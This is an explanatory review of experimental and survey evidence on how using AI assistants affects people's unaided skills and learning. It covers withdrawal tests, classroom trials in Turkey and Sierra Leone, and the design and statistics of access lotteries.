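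Liu and colleagues randomized only access to the assistant, and people decided for themselves what to ask it. They say that comparing the kinds of user therefore does not necessarily show cause and effect, so we can't conclude from it that hints are harmless and answers harmful. The three kinds of user had done about equally well on the pretest, which is some reassurance, though three easy problems can't reveal much about differences in skill.

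The 37 people who chose to ignore the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Neither group had used AI, so the assistant can hardly have caused the difference. People who turn down answers are probably better at fractions or more determined than average, and people who ask only for hints may be too. If so, some of the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers comes from differences between the people, and the size of that part can't be determined from these data. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people an assistant that gives only hints, as a trial in high-school mathematics has done.

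In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) deducted points for AI help to try to influence whether people asked for it. They had 124 graduates put six objects in order according to a set of logical rules. The participants worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without an AI that could reveal the position of one object per request, and finally alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, minus either 0.1 or 0.18 for each request.

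People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute between the first and last rounds, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. Offloading theory predicts this order, but the statistical evidence for the differences is weak. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, and that the number of requests made no difference after accounting for this. This makes the advice to use AI actively more precise, but the participants again chose how long to think.

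### Surprise, frustration or lost skill

*Skinner's AI*, a flyingpenguin blog post, argues that Liu and colleagues measured withdrawal rather than lost ability. On this view, the experiment trained people to expect a correct answer every time they asked, abruptly stopped the answers, and recorded their behaviour over the next few minutes. Psychologists have known for decades that behaviour changes when a reliable reward stops. The post adds that the pretest showed people's real ability, and the groups did equally well on it.

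The objection is partly right. All the tests came immediately after the removal, and nobody was retested the next day, when any annoyance would have passed but a lost skill would not have returned. The control group's side panel does not solve this, because few people would miss a list of worked examples as much as a machine that gives them the answers. But the removal was not a complete surprise, since Liu and colleagues had told people at the start that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, though not which ones. The blogger also complains that the researchers gave the assistant the answers in advance, but this matters little for fractions, which an ordinary assistant gets right anyway.

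Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so the extra skips explain about 9 points of the 16-point gap in the first fraction experiment and 3 points of the 6-point gap in the second. The rest comes from people who tried and failed. These failures suggest that frustration did more than make people quit, but they don't rule it out as the cause of the whole gap, because frustrated people also make careless mistakes.

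The logic-puzzle experiment is a useful comparison because it paid people for each puzzle they solved in the final round. In that round, people placed about the same number of objects correctly whether or not they had used AI. The group that had previously had cheap AI help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who never had AI. People who lose an assistant may still be able to do the work if they have a reason to, only more slowly, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for us to be confident of that.

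Even if the blogger is right about the mechanism, giving up more easily whenever AI is missing leaves a person worse off and is part of what dependence means. The important question is how long the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues warn that small losses could build up over months or years of daily use until they are hard to reverse. Their experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so this is a hypothesis, and it is equally possible that people adjust to losing the tool within an hour.

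### Brain recordings of essay writers

The most widely reported evidence for offloading is much weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of students around Boston while they wrote short essays. Each student wrote three essays over several months, using ChatGPT, Google or no tool for all three. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. The researchers called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

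The fourth essay matters most for dependence. ChatGPT users wrote it without the tool, and people who had worked unaided wrote it with ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed lower brain connectivity than people who had written unaided from the start. But the team recruited 60 students and analysed 54, and only 18 of those wrote a fourth essay. They also wrote on a topic they had already covered. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, suggested in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that a weaker brain response could therefore mean they were repeating themselves. A group writing a fourth essay with the same tool on a familiar topic would have helped to show whether the difference came from earlier ChatGPT use or from repetition.

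In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that it would have needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but 54 people is far too few to meet it, and 18 could not come close. The critics also found that the team had run up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how it corrected for the resulting false positives. The study's paper reports in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their fourth essays more accurately than the other group, and in another that the opposite was true.

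The meaning of the brain measure is also uncertain. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can be a sign of deep engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* recounts that after headlines claimed ChatGPT makes people dumber, Kosmyna said the study had found no such thing. The difficulty with quoting is easier to interpret, because people remember sentences better when they wrote them. This difficulty suggests that students who use ChatGPT plausibly think less about their essays while writing them, but it does not show that they become worse writers.

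### Surveys of people's own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of their tasks. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically and whether six kinds of thinking, such as analysing and evaluating, had taken more or less effort with AI. Participants more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in themselves reported more. They also described spending less effort on producing material and more on checking it and fitting it to their needs.

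The survey is good evidence of how people experience AI at work, and its examples come from real jobs, unlike those in the fraction experiments. But offloading by definition reduces effort. An accountant who thinks less about adding up columns may have lost nothing, or may have stopped noticing errors. The survey cannot distinguish these cases because it did not test people's unassisted skill. Participants also judged their own thinking, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is hard to observe in oneself.

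The link with confidence may arise because trust in AI makes people careless, or because people rightly trust it more on easy tasks that need little thought. Microsoft Research suggests that people check less when the stakes are low and more when they are high, which would be sensible unless they misjudge which tasks are low-stakes.

Other surveys link AI use to people's general abilities. Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) links heavier use to weaker critical thinking, and *PAUSE* (2026) cites a study in which students who used ChatGPT heavily reported growing difficulty retaining knowledge. Such a link would appear even if AI had no effect, as long as people who already think less critically use it more. That is plausible, because people with lower ability and less confidence offloaded more in experiments that didn't involve AI. Testing the same people before and after they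 start using AI would at least show whether the weaker abilities came first.

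## Tests taken after the AI is removed

The surveys could not settle whether AI weakens people's skills, because nobody tested the participants without it. In a withdrawal test, researchers randomly choose who gets an AI assistant for a task, take the assistant away, and then give everyone the same test, including a control group that never had it. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments worked this way and found a small loss after about ten minutes of use. Results from other withdrawal tests range from a loss of about 0.7 SD to a gain of about 0.4 SD.

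### Choices that decide the result

Suppose a school gives half its classes an AI assistant for an hour of practice on quadratic equations. A test five minutes later measures what pupils remember while the lesson is fresh, along with any annoyance at losing the tool. A test six weeks later measures what they have kept, which matters more. The two results can conflict, as they did for the people who learned to follow a target with a joystick. But the later test is harder to interpret, because some pupils will be absent and others may have studied the topic again in the meantime.

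The choice of questions matters as much as the timing. If the test repeats the practice problems, pupils can do well by remembering answers the AI supplied. New problems of the same kind show whether they learned the method. The test also has to cover the part of the work the AI took over. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, left questions about writing code out of their test of programmers, because programmers can easily fix small syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. Their test could therefore detect a loss of understanding but not a loss of the ability to write code alone.

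A pupil may learn more with AI than with a textbook and less than with a good teacher, so the result also depends on what the control group has. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describe a 2025 trial in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 got help from a human tutor, Google's LearnLM system under a tutor's supervision, or pre-written hints. The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's replies with little or no editing, and LearnLM did about as well as the human tutors. That is encouraging for schools that can't afford tutors, but a comparison with human tutors can't show how much pupils would have learned without help.

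Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that AI can change how long students study as well as how much they learn per minute. An experiment that fixes study time measures only learning per minute, while one that lets students stop when they like measures the combined effect.

The control group has to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of that group used it anyway. In a second pilot, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings.

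### Turkish pupils with two kinds of tutor

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, ran a withdrawal test with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They assigned each of about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 to one of three conditions for four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils solved practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

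The control classes practised with their course books and notes. Some of the other classes had laptops with "GPT Base", a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and told to act as a tutor. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was also given the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

In the practice period, the control classes scored 28 points out of 100. The GPT Base classes scored 14 points more (a 48% gain) and the GPT Tutor classes 36 points more (127%). On the exam, the control classes scored 32 points and the GPT Base classes scored 5.4 points fewer, a drop of 17%, or about 0.19 SD, with a 95% range from roughly 1 to 10 points. The GPT Tutor classes scored 0.4 points below the control classes, which could easily be chance. Their range rules out a benefit of more than about 2 points,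 so GPT Tutor avoided the harm but taught pupils little or nothing more than the textbook did.

GPT Base often gave wrong answers. Its users' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, only 51% of the replies were correct. Pupils did much worse during practice on the problems it usually got wrong. If wrong answers had caused the harm, pupils would also have done especially badly on the exam versions of those problems, but errors of reasoning, by far the most common kind, brought no clear extra loss there. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils lost out mainly by using the chatbot as a crutch. Newer models rarely fail at school mathematics, but better answers would not have removed the main cause of the harm, and they make copying more rewarding.

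Pupils in this trial had an incentive to copy, because practice scores counted towards their grades. Those with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

The trial shows that GPT Tutor was safer than GPT Base, but not which feature made it safer, because GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had correct solutions and teachers' notes. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that they tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. The trial also covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were new.

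### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's main experiment involved 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who had not, a difference of 0.74 SD (the paper reports it as 17%). With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which gave them practice at debugging. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people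 without it did not.

The researchers told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them all a flat $150. Employers also press people for speed, but these programmers had no need to understand Trio after the study. Someone who expects to maintain the code for years might use the assistant more carefully.

### Trials in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes asked 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States to spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on it. All of them could use an introductory text, the web and the college library. About half could also use AI, and ChatGPT was already open in their browsers. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a five-question test without aids. The students without AI access answered 56% correctly, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points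 higher, a gain of 0.28 SD.

A week later, the students took a longer test and wrote another essay, both unannounced and without AI. The AI group scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) higher on the test, and its essays were 0.24 SD better. Neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. About half of the immediate test gain lasted when measured in percentage points, but three-quarters lasted when measured in SDs, because scores on the longer test were less spread out. The July version of Contractor and Reyes's paper reported an immediate gain of 0.27 SD, of which about 76% persisted, but the October revision replaced both figures.

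Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because students who had been allowed AI while studying were more likely to break the rules on the test that followed. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted to this, the gain fell to 0.15 SD. Nobody did so on the test a week later, so cheating is less likely to have inflated the smaller gain measured then.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants had to study a short report, explain what was wrong and propose a solution, and about half of them had an AI assistant. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 SD among less educated participants and 0.83 SD among the more educated. Everyone then had to state the root cause again and answer two multiple-choice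 questions about the report, without the assistant. Among the less educated, those who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not. Among the more educated, the difference was 0.07 SD, which could be chance.

These people did not have to solve anything new. The assistant had often already told them the root cause, so they could do well by remembering it, and Cruces and colleagues write of gains that "carry over" instead of calling them learning. The result still shows that people had paid some attention to what the AI wrote. About 13% of the control group seems to have used AI against the rules, which probably made the measured gain smaller.

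*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest gains in writing. In one of its experiments, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as making a text easy to read. Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it to follow the principles. Others practised alone or not at all. The people with the tool spent slightly less time than those who practised alone, typed about a quarter as much and reported less effort. Yet when everyone rewrote a new letter without AI, those who had used the tool scored 0.38 SD higher than those who had practised alone. A day later the gap was 0.41 SD.

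In another experiment, Lira and colleagues compared the tool with stronger alternatives. People who practised with it later wrote better letters than those who had searched Google for examples and tips (by 0.46 SD) and those who had received personal feedback from professional editors (by 0.20 SD). In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter revised by the AI, with no further practice, improved as much as those who practised with the tool, so those who practised with it were probably learning from a good example.

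The raters scored letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, which favoured people who had just seen the tool apply them. Other judges read pairs of letters and chose the applicant they would rather interview. They chose people who had practised with AI 54% of the time and people who had practised alone 50% of the time. By this measure, AI practice was no better than the editors' feedback. Practising with AI probably does help job applicants, but less than the scores suggest.

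### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing students. He gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT as they liked, while the others were limited to notes, textbooks, articles and ordinary search engines. About 45 days later, he invited them to a session without saying what it was for and gave them a 20-question test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD (range 0.24 to 1.12).

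Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Similar numbers remained in each group, which is somewhat reassuring, but different kinds of student may have dropped out of each. Barcaui did not check whether the control group avoided AI, and if some of them used it, the true loss is probably larger than measured. Each student prepared one topic but was tested on the whole set, so many questions covered material the student had not prepared. Barcaui also argues that AI users forgot faster, but without a test straight after the presentations, there is no way to know whether they forgot more or had learned less to begin with.

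ChatGPT users reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in test scores shrank from 1.1 to 0.65 points on a ten-point scale. The adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of study time, because students chose how long to study and their choice may have depended on their motivation. A university deciding whether to allow ChatGPT needs the unadjusted figure, because it includes the effect of students studying less.

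### Why the signs differ

| Trial | What people without AI had | Unaided test | Effect of earlier AI access (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Books and notes | Same session, similar problems | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Books and notes | Same session, similar problems | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Instructions and examples | Same session, quiz on the library | −0.74 |
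| Barcaui | Books and web search | 45 days later, all topics | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Books and web search | Same session; a week later | +0.28; +0.21 |
| Cruces and colleagues | The task's own report | Same session, same problem | +0.17 (less educated); +0.07 (more educated) |
| Lira and colleagues | Solo practice | Same session; a day later | +0.38; +0.41 |

The apparent effect of AI depends partly on how much people would have learned without it. Suppose that working through a set of problems alone raises a pupil's score by 8 points, while reading an AI's solutions raises it by 3. AI then appears to lower the score by 5 points, although the pupil learned something from it. If working alone adds only 1 point and reading a good solution adds 5, AI appears to raise the score by 4.

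The cover-letter experiments resemble the second calculation. The day after practising alone, people wrote letters only 0.05 SD better than those of people who had not practised at all, so the AI tool replaced practice that taught almost nothing. In the Turkish school and the programming study, AI replaced valuable practice. Pupils who solved the practice problems themselves were preparing for an exam with very similar problems, and the programmers without AI were fixing their own errors shortly before a quiz on finding errors.

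Study time probably explains much of the difference between Barcaui's result and Contractor and Reyes's, since both tested students on their knowledge of technical topics. At Middlebury, where Contractor and Reyes's students had little else to do for 35 minutes, those with AI studied as long as those without, but spent less of the time writing and more of it reading and searching. Barcaui's students in Brazil could finish early, and those with ChatGPT did. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. In that trial, Anand and Idan told 179 students, mostly engineers, to study language models for at least three hours a day over three days, using either ChatGPT alone or anything except language models. On average, the ChatGPT group did better on the exam that followed. But these trials differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet run the same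 trial with both fixed and free study time.

What people are rewarded for also matters. The Turkish pupils earned marks for practice answers whether or not they had worked them out themselves, and the programmers earned nothing extra for a better quiz score. At Middlebury, students got lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays. In Contractor and Reyes's mathematical model, a student divides effort between research and writing, both of which build knowledge. AI makes research more productive, but it can also write the essay. A student who lets it do so no longer gets a better essay by working harder, so does less of both. In this model, AI helps people who want the knowledge and harms people who only want the finished product, and schools can influence which they want by how they award marks.

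### What the researchers randomized

All the trials in the table randomized access to AI rather than its use. At Middlebury, about 30% of the students who could use AI did not. The gain of 7.2 points is therefore an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered access, including on students who did not use it. If the offer made no difference to those students, the effect on those who used AI is 7.2 divided by 0.7, or about 10 points. A college deciding whether to permit AI needs the 7.2-point estimate, though a student deciding whether to use ChatGPT might prefer the 10-point one.

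Researchers can also randomize the design of a tool, as Bastani and colleagues did. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same AI. In four of them, getting people to do more of the thinking raised their later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In another, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Design can therefore affect learning, but discouraging copying does not always raise scores, perhaps because copying is partly a symptom of not wanting to study or not knowing how.

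The evidence is much weaker on how different ways of using AI affect learning, because researchers could only observe which ways people chose. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the programmers who had AI into six groups by how they used it. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and scored 65% on the quiz, roughly the same as the control group. Four had the AI write all the code and scored 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code and scored 24%. Two had it write the code, then asked questions about the result, and scored 86%. In groups this small, one unusual person can change the ranking, and weaker programmers may have asked for more help because they were struggling.

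Contractor and Reyes report a similar pattern. Students who used ChatGPT mainly for explanations still scored 0.24 SD above the control group on the test a week later, while those who had it write for them had lost their advantage on the essay. But the second group was only six or seven students, 9% of about 70 AI users. In the July version of the paper, they had put 32% of users in that group, so such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers distinguish AI that helps students from AI that does the work for them.

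Among participants who got a lot of help from the AI, Cruces and colleagues found that those who spent more time than average on the task did much better on the follow-up questions than those who finished quickly, although both groups had handed in equally good answers. Participants chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found no overall effect of AI access on learning in two laboratory experiments and report that the effect depended on how students used it.

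Anand and Idan avoided part of this problem by asking students to rate their skill with AI before the study, so the study could not affect the ratings. Skilled users gained a lot from ChatGPT, while the least skilled gained little or lost ground. Skill with AI may still go along with other advantages, however. Anand and Idan also randomly gave some beginners a map of the main concepts to study, which made their results less unequal.

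### Pooling the trials

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomized experiments in which students used AI for a learning task and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a 95% range from 0.08 to 0.29. This is large for education research, where the median effect on standardized tests across a collection of 747 randomized trials was 0.10 SD. Structured tutoring by humans produces about 0.29 SD. The 95% range covers only uncertainty about the average. Individual programmes can fall well outside it, as the Turkish classes with GPT Base did, so a ministry can't assume that its own programme would produce 0.19 SD.

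Publication bias could distort this average, because researchers and journals prefer to publish striking results over null ones. A trial with 26 people in each group, like Shen and Tamkin's, normally needs to measure a gap of at least 0.56 SD to reach statistical significance. If the true effect were 0.2 SD, every significant result from trials of that size would be at least about 2.8 times the true effect or have the wrong sign. Shen and Tamkin knew about this problem. Their last pilot, with 20 people, found a loss of 1.7 SD, and they planned the main study assuming the real loss was half that. The main study found a loss of 0.74 SD, though they had also changed the tasks slightly.

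Publication bias in research on AI and learning may not favour one side, since "AI makes students smarter" and "AI makes students stupid" both attract attention. Trials that found little are the most likely to be missing, and adding them would pull the average of 0.19 SD towards zero. Researchers can limit the problem by registering a trial before they run it, because others can then see that it took place even if no paper appears. Bastani, Shen, Contractor, Cruces, Lira and their co-authors all did this.

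Pooled studies have also been little help in predicting where AI works best. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant differences between disciplines, types of task, AI products or versions of ChatGPT, or between short and long interventions. It suggests that older and newer models had similar results because the teaching tasks rarely needed the newer models' extra abilities. Real differences may still exist, however, because differences between groups of studies are hard to detect. The trials described here gave people AI for between a few minutes and two weeks, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

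## Randomizing who is offered access

A national programme gives AI to tens of thousands of people for a year or longer, and its officials have to decide who gets an account and when. If they decide at random, they can measure how AI affects people in ordinary life, for little more than they would already spend on the accounts.

### Building a draw into the rollout

The simplest method is a lottery. If more than 100,000 young Malaysians applied for the country's 100,000 free subscriptions, the government could draw the winners at random, keep the losers' contact details and test both groups a year later.

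A ministry that plans to give every school access to AI can randomize which schools get it first. For example, half the schools could start this September and the other half next September, with the waiting schools serving as the control group. The comparison ends when they join, so researchers can measure only the effects of one year of access.

Estonia also started in phases, with vocational schools joining a year after upper secondary schools, but the organisers chose the order by type of school. The two kinds of school differ so much that researchers could learn little about AI by comparing their students. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, told Õpetajate Leht that every vocational school he knew of had asked to join. When every school wants a place, a draw is also a fair way to decide which schools wait.

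Where everyone already has access, researchers can randomize encouragement instead, for example by emailing a random half of students about what the assistant can do. Where friends would share accounts, researchers can randomize whole schools or towns rather than individuals.

### The offer and the use

Suppose a ministry offers an AI assistant to a random half of its pupils. About a year later, the pupils with the offer score 0.04 SD lower than the others on a test taken without AI. Over that year, 60% of the pupils with the offer use AI, as do 20% of the others, on their own accounts. The difference in scores is the intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone who got the offer, whether or not they used AI.

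As in the Middlebury trial, the effect of using AI is larger than the effect of offering it. The offer changed the behaviour of only 60 − 20 = 40% of pupils, and if it did nothing to anyone else, the whole loss must come from them:

effect of use = −0.04 / (0.60 − 0.20) = −0.10 SD

This estimate is valid only if the offer affects scores solely through AI use. Suppose the ministry also trained the teachers of the pupils who got the offer, and this raised scores by 0.02 SD. Then the added AI use must have lowered scores by 0.06 SD on average to produce a net loss of 0.04 SD, and the average effect on pupils who used AI because of the offer is −0.06/0.40 = −0.15 SD. The calculation also assumes that nobody gave up AI because of the offer.

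Even if both assumptions hold, the −0.10 applies only to the 40% of pupils who use AI because of the offer. It doesn't cover the 20% who would have found AI on their own, who may be the keenest pupils or the ones most inclined to copy.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial with 80% power for an effect would detect it, at the usual standard of statistical significance, in 80 out of 100 repetitions. With two equal groups and an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs

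n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% standard and the 0.84 from the demand for 80% power. For d = 0.04, this gives 15.68/0.0016 = 9,800 pupils in each group.

Randomizing whole classes instead of individual pupils requires a larger sample, because classmates share a teacher and so 25 of them provide less information than 25 pupils from different classes. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, the sample has to be 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4 times as large, or about 33,000 pupils (1,300 classes) in each group.

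The next table keeps the effect of use at 0.10 SD and changes only how many people use AI.

| Use AI with the offer | Use AI without it | Effect of the offer | Needed per group, drawing pupils | Needed per group, drawing classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 5,300 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.04 SD | 9,800 | 33,000 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 133,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 533,000 |

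An experiment on access quickly becomes impossible as more people use AI on their own. In Estonia, about 85% of upper secondary students already used language models weekly in 2024, according to research that Plantera, in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*, attributes to Tallinn University. A trial there can compare a teaching app with ordinary ChatGPT, or guided with unguided use, but it's probably too late to compare AI with no AI.

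Researchers can detect smaller effects with the same number of pupils by testing everyone before the trial starts and by randomizing classes within each school and grade. Testing beforehand roughly halves the sample needed if early and late scores have a correlation of 0.7. Randomizing within schools and grades helps because much of the difference between classes is a difference between schools. Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar calculated in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* that 35% of the variation in early scores lay between classes in the Sierra Leonean schools of a trial described below, but only about 7% did within a school and grade. With their 48 classes of about 30 pupils, a trial that randomized within schools could detect effects above about 0.26 SD, compared with about 0.49 SD for one that ignored schools.

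Small trials that find "no effect" often rule out very little. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes with a web browser, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and written advice on how to learn with it. On an unaided exam, students with plain ChatGPT scored 0.04 SD above the browser group. With about 190 students in each group, the margin of error is 0.2 SD either way, so the true effect could be a gain or a loss larger than the effect of most school reforms.

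### When access spills over

A spillover is an effect of one person's access on people who do not have it. A pupil with an assistant may pass on its answers to a friend in the control group, or a teacher may learn a better explanation of fractions from the assistant and use it in every class. Both would raise the control group's scores and make AI look less useful than it is. Spillovers can also exaggerate the benefit, for example if pupils who lose the draw become discouraged.

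Competition for jobs is the hardest case for a lottery among individuals. In experiments by Lira and colleagues, practicing with AI helped people write better cover letters. But if the number of jobs is fixed, any job one applicant gets is unavailable to the others. The lottery would show its winners doing well but would not reveal that total employment had not changed.

A two-stage design can detect this. Researchers first randomly assign each town a share of people who will get the offer, say 0% or 75%, and then randomly choose who gets it within each town. Suppose 50% of jobseekers find work in the towns with no offers. In the towns with 75%, 54% of those with the offer find work and 44% of those without. Within these towns, the offer seems to raise employment by 10 percentage points. But 6 of those points come from people without the offer doing worse than people in the towns with no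 offers, and average employment rose only from 50% to 0.75 × 54 + 0.25 × 44 = 51.5%. Adding towns with a 25% share would show how the harm grows as access spreads, which matters to a government that plans to offer access to everyone.

The drawback is that such a design needs many towns, because ten towns give only ten independent measurements of a town-wide effect, no matter how many people live in them.

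### What happened when governments gave out computers

Romania's government ran a similar programme with computers, giving poor families vouchers to buy one. The economists Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches compared children whose family income was just below the cut-off for a voucher with children just above it. The children whose families got vouchers earned lower grades but scored higher on a test of computer skills.

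Robert Fairlie and Jonathan Robinson used a lottery to give free computers to about half of 1,123 California schoolchildren who had none at home. The children who received them used computers much more, but their grades, test scores and attendance did not change, and the trial was large enough to rule out even modest effects. In Peru, Julián Cristia and colleagues studied a programme that gave laptops to randomly chosen rural primary schools, and found no gain in mathematics or language after 15 months. Researchers who followed Peruvian schools for ten years found better computer skills but still no improvement in school results.

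The children learned to use the device but got no better at their school subjects. A trial of AI access should therefore test skill with the assistant and unaided knowledge separately, because a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the other. These trials are a weaker guide to the size of AI's effects. A laptop in 2009 could distract a child from an essay, but it could not write the essay or tutor the child. AI can do both, so it could do more good and more harm.

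### Field trials of AI in teaching

Stanford's SCALE Initiative, in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counted 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in its March review. Most of the trials test AI together with a lesson plan, a teacher and set hours, and few test access to AI alone.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial that Google ran with the organisation Fab AI, involving 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the team randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Gemini that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. Teachers used it in two of the four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing and the other taking notes. All pupils later took a paper test, so the trial measured unassisted skill.

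The offer raised scores by 0.258 SD, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.49, after adjusting for pupils' earlier test results. Ogando Portela and colleagues had committed in advance to interpreting this figure jointly with a simpler estimate that ignores the earlier tests. That estimate was close, at 0.216 SD, but not statistically significant. The pupils with Gemini had started slightly behind, which is a good reason to prefer the adjusted figure. A gain is likely, but it could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

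The effect also varied widely. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, so a few unusual teachers could have produced that result. Pupils who started one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, and those who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google acknowledges that this would widen the gap between strong and weak pupils.

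Many of the teachers taught both Gemini and control classes. Google placed a monitor in every school to look for spillovers, and the monitors reported only two incidents, both involving a control pupil who sat in on part of a Gemini lesson. But monitors usually stayed outside the classrooms, and one teacher in a focus group described preparing lesson notes with Gemini "almost every blessed day", which may have helped the control classes too. Spillovers could also have widened the measured gap, though Google argues they could only have narrowed it. Another teacher described having to beg excluded pupils for patience, and disappointed pupils may have worked less.

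### Is "years of learning" a fair conversion?

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), which announced the results, described the 0.258 SD gained in eight weeks as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The conversion assumes that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year. The gain equals more than a year of progress largely because pupils there usually learn so little in a year.

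The conversion is misleading. It hides the uncertainty, since the same arithmetic turns the 95% range into about two months to three years. Half of the test questions covered what the classes had studied that term, and pupils usually gain more on a test matched to their lessons than on a broad one. The pupils also did not cover an extra year of the syllabus, and nobody has reported whether they kept the gain after the trial. Google also describes the gain as moving a pupil in the middle of the group up to the 60th percentile, which is fairer.

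The announcement's larger claim, a gain of 1.8 to 2.5 years for pupils who completed the requested 12 hours, has a further problem. It rests on an effect of 0.38 SD, which Google got by attributing the whole gain to the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours (0.258/0.69 is about 0.37). That is correct only if the other 31% gained nothing from the hours they attended. Google also estimated a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, or 0.19 SD for 12 hours, half as much. This method is valid only if the offer works solely through use, so pupils with any use have to count as users, not only those above a threshold.

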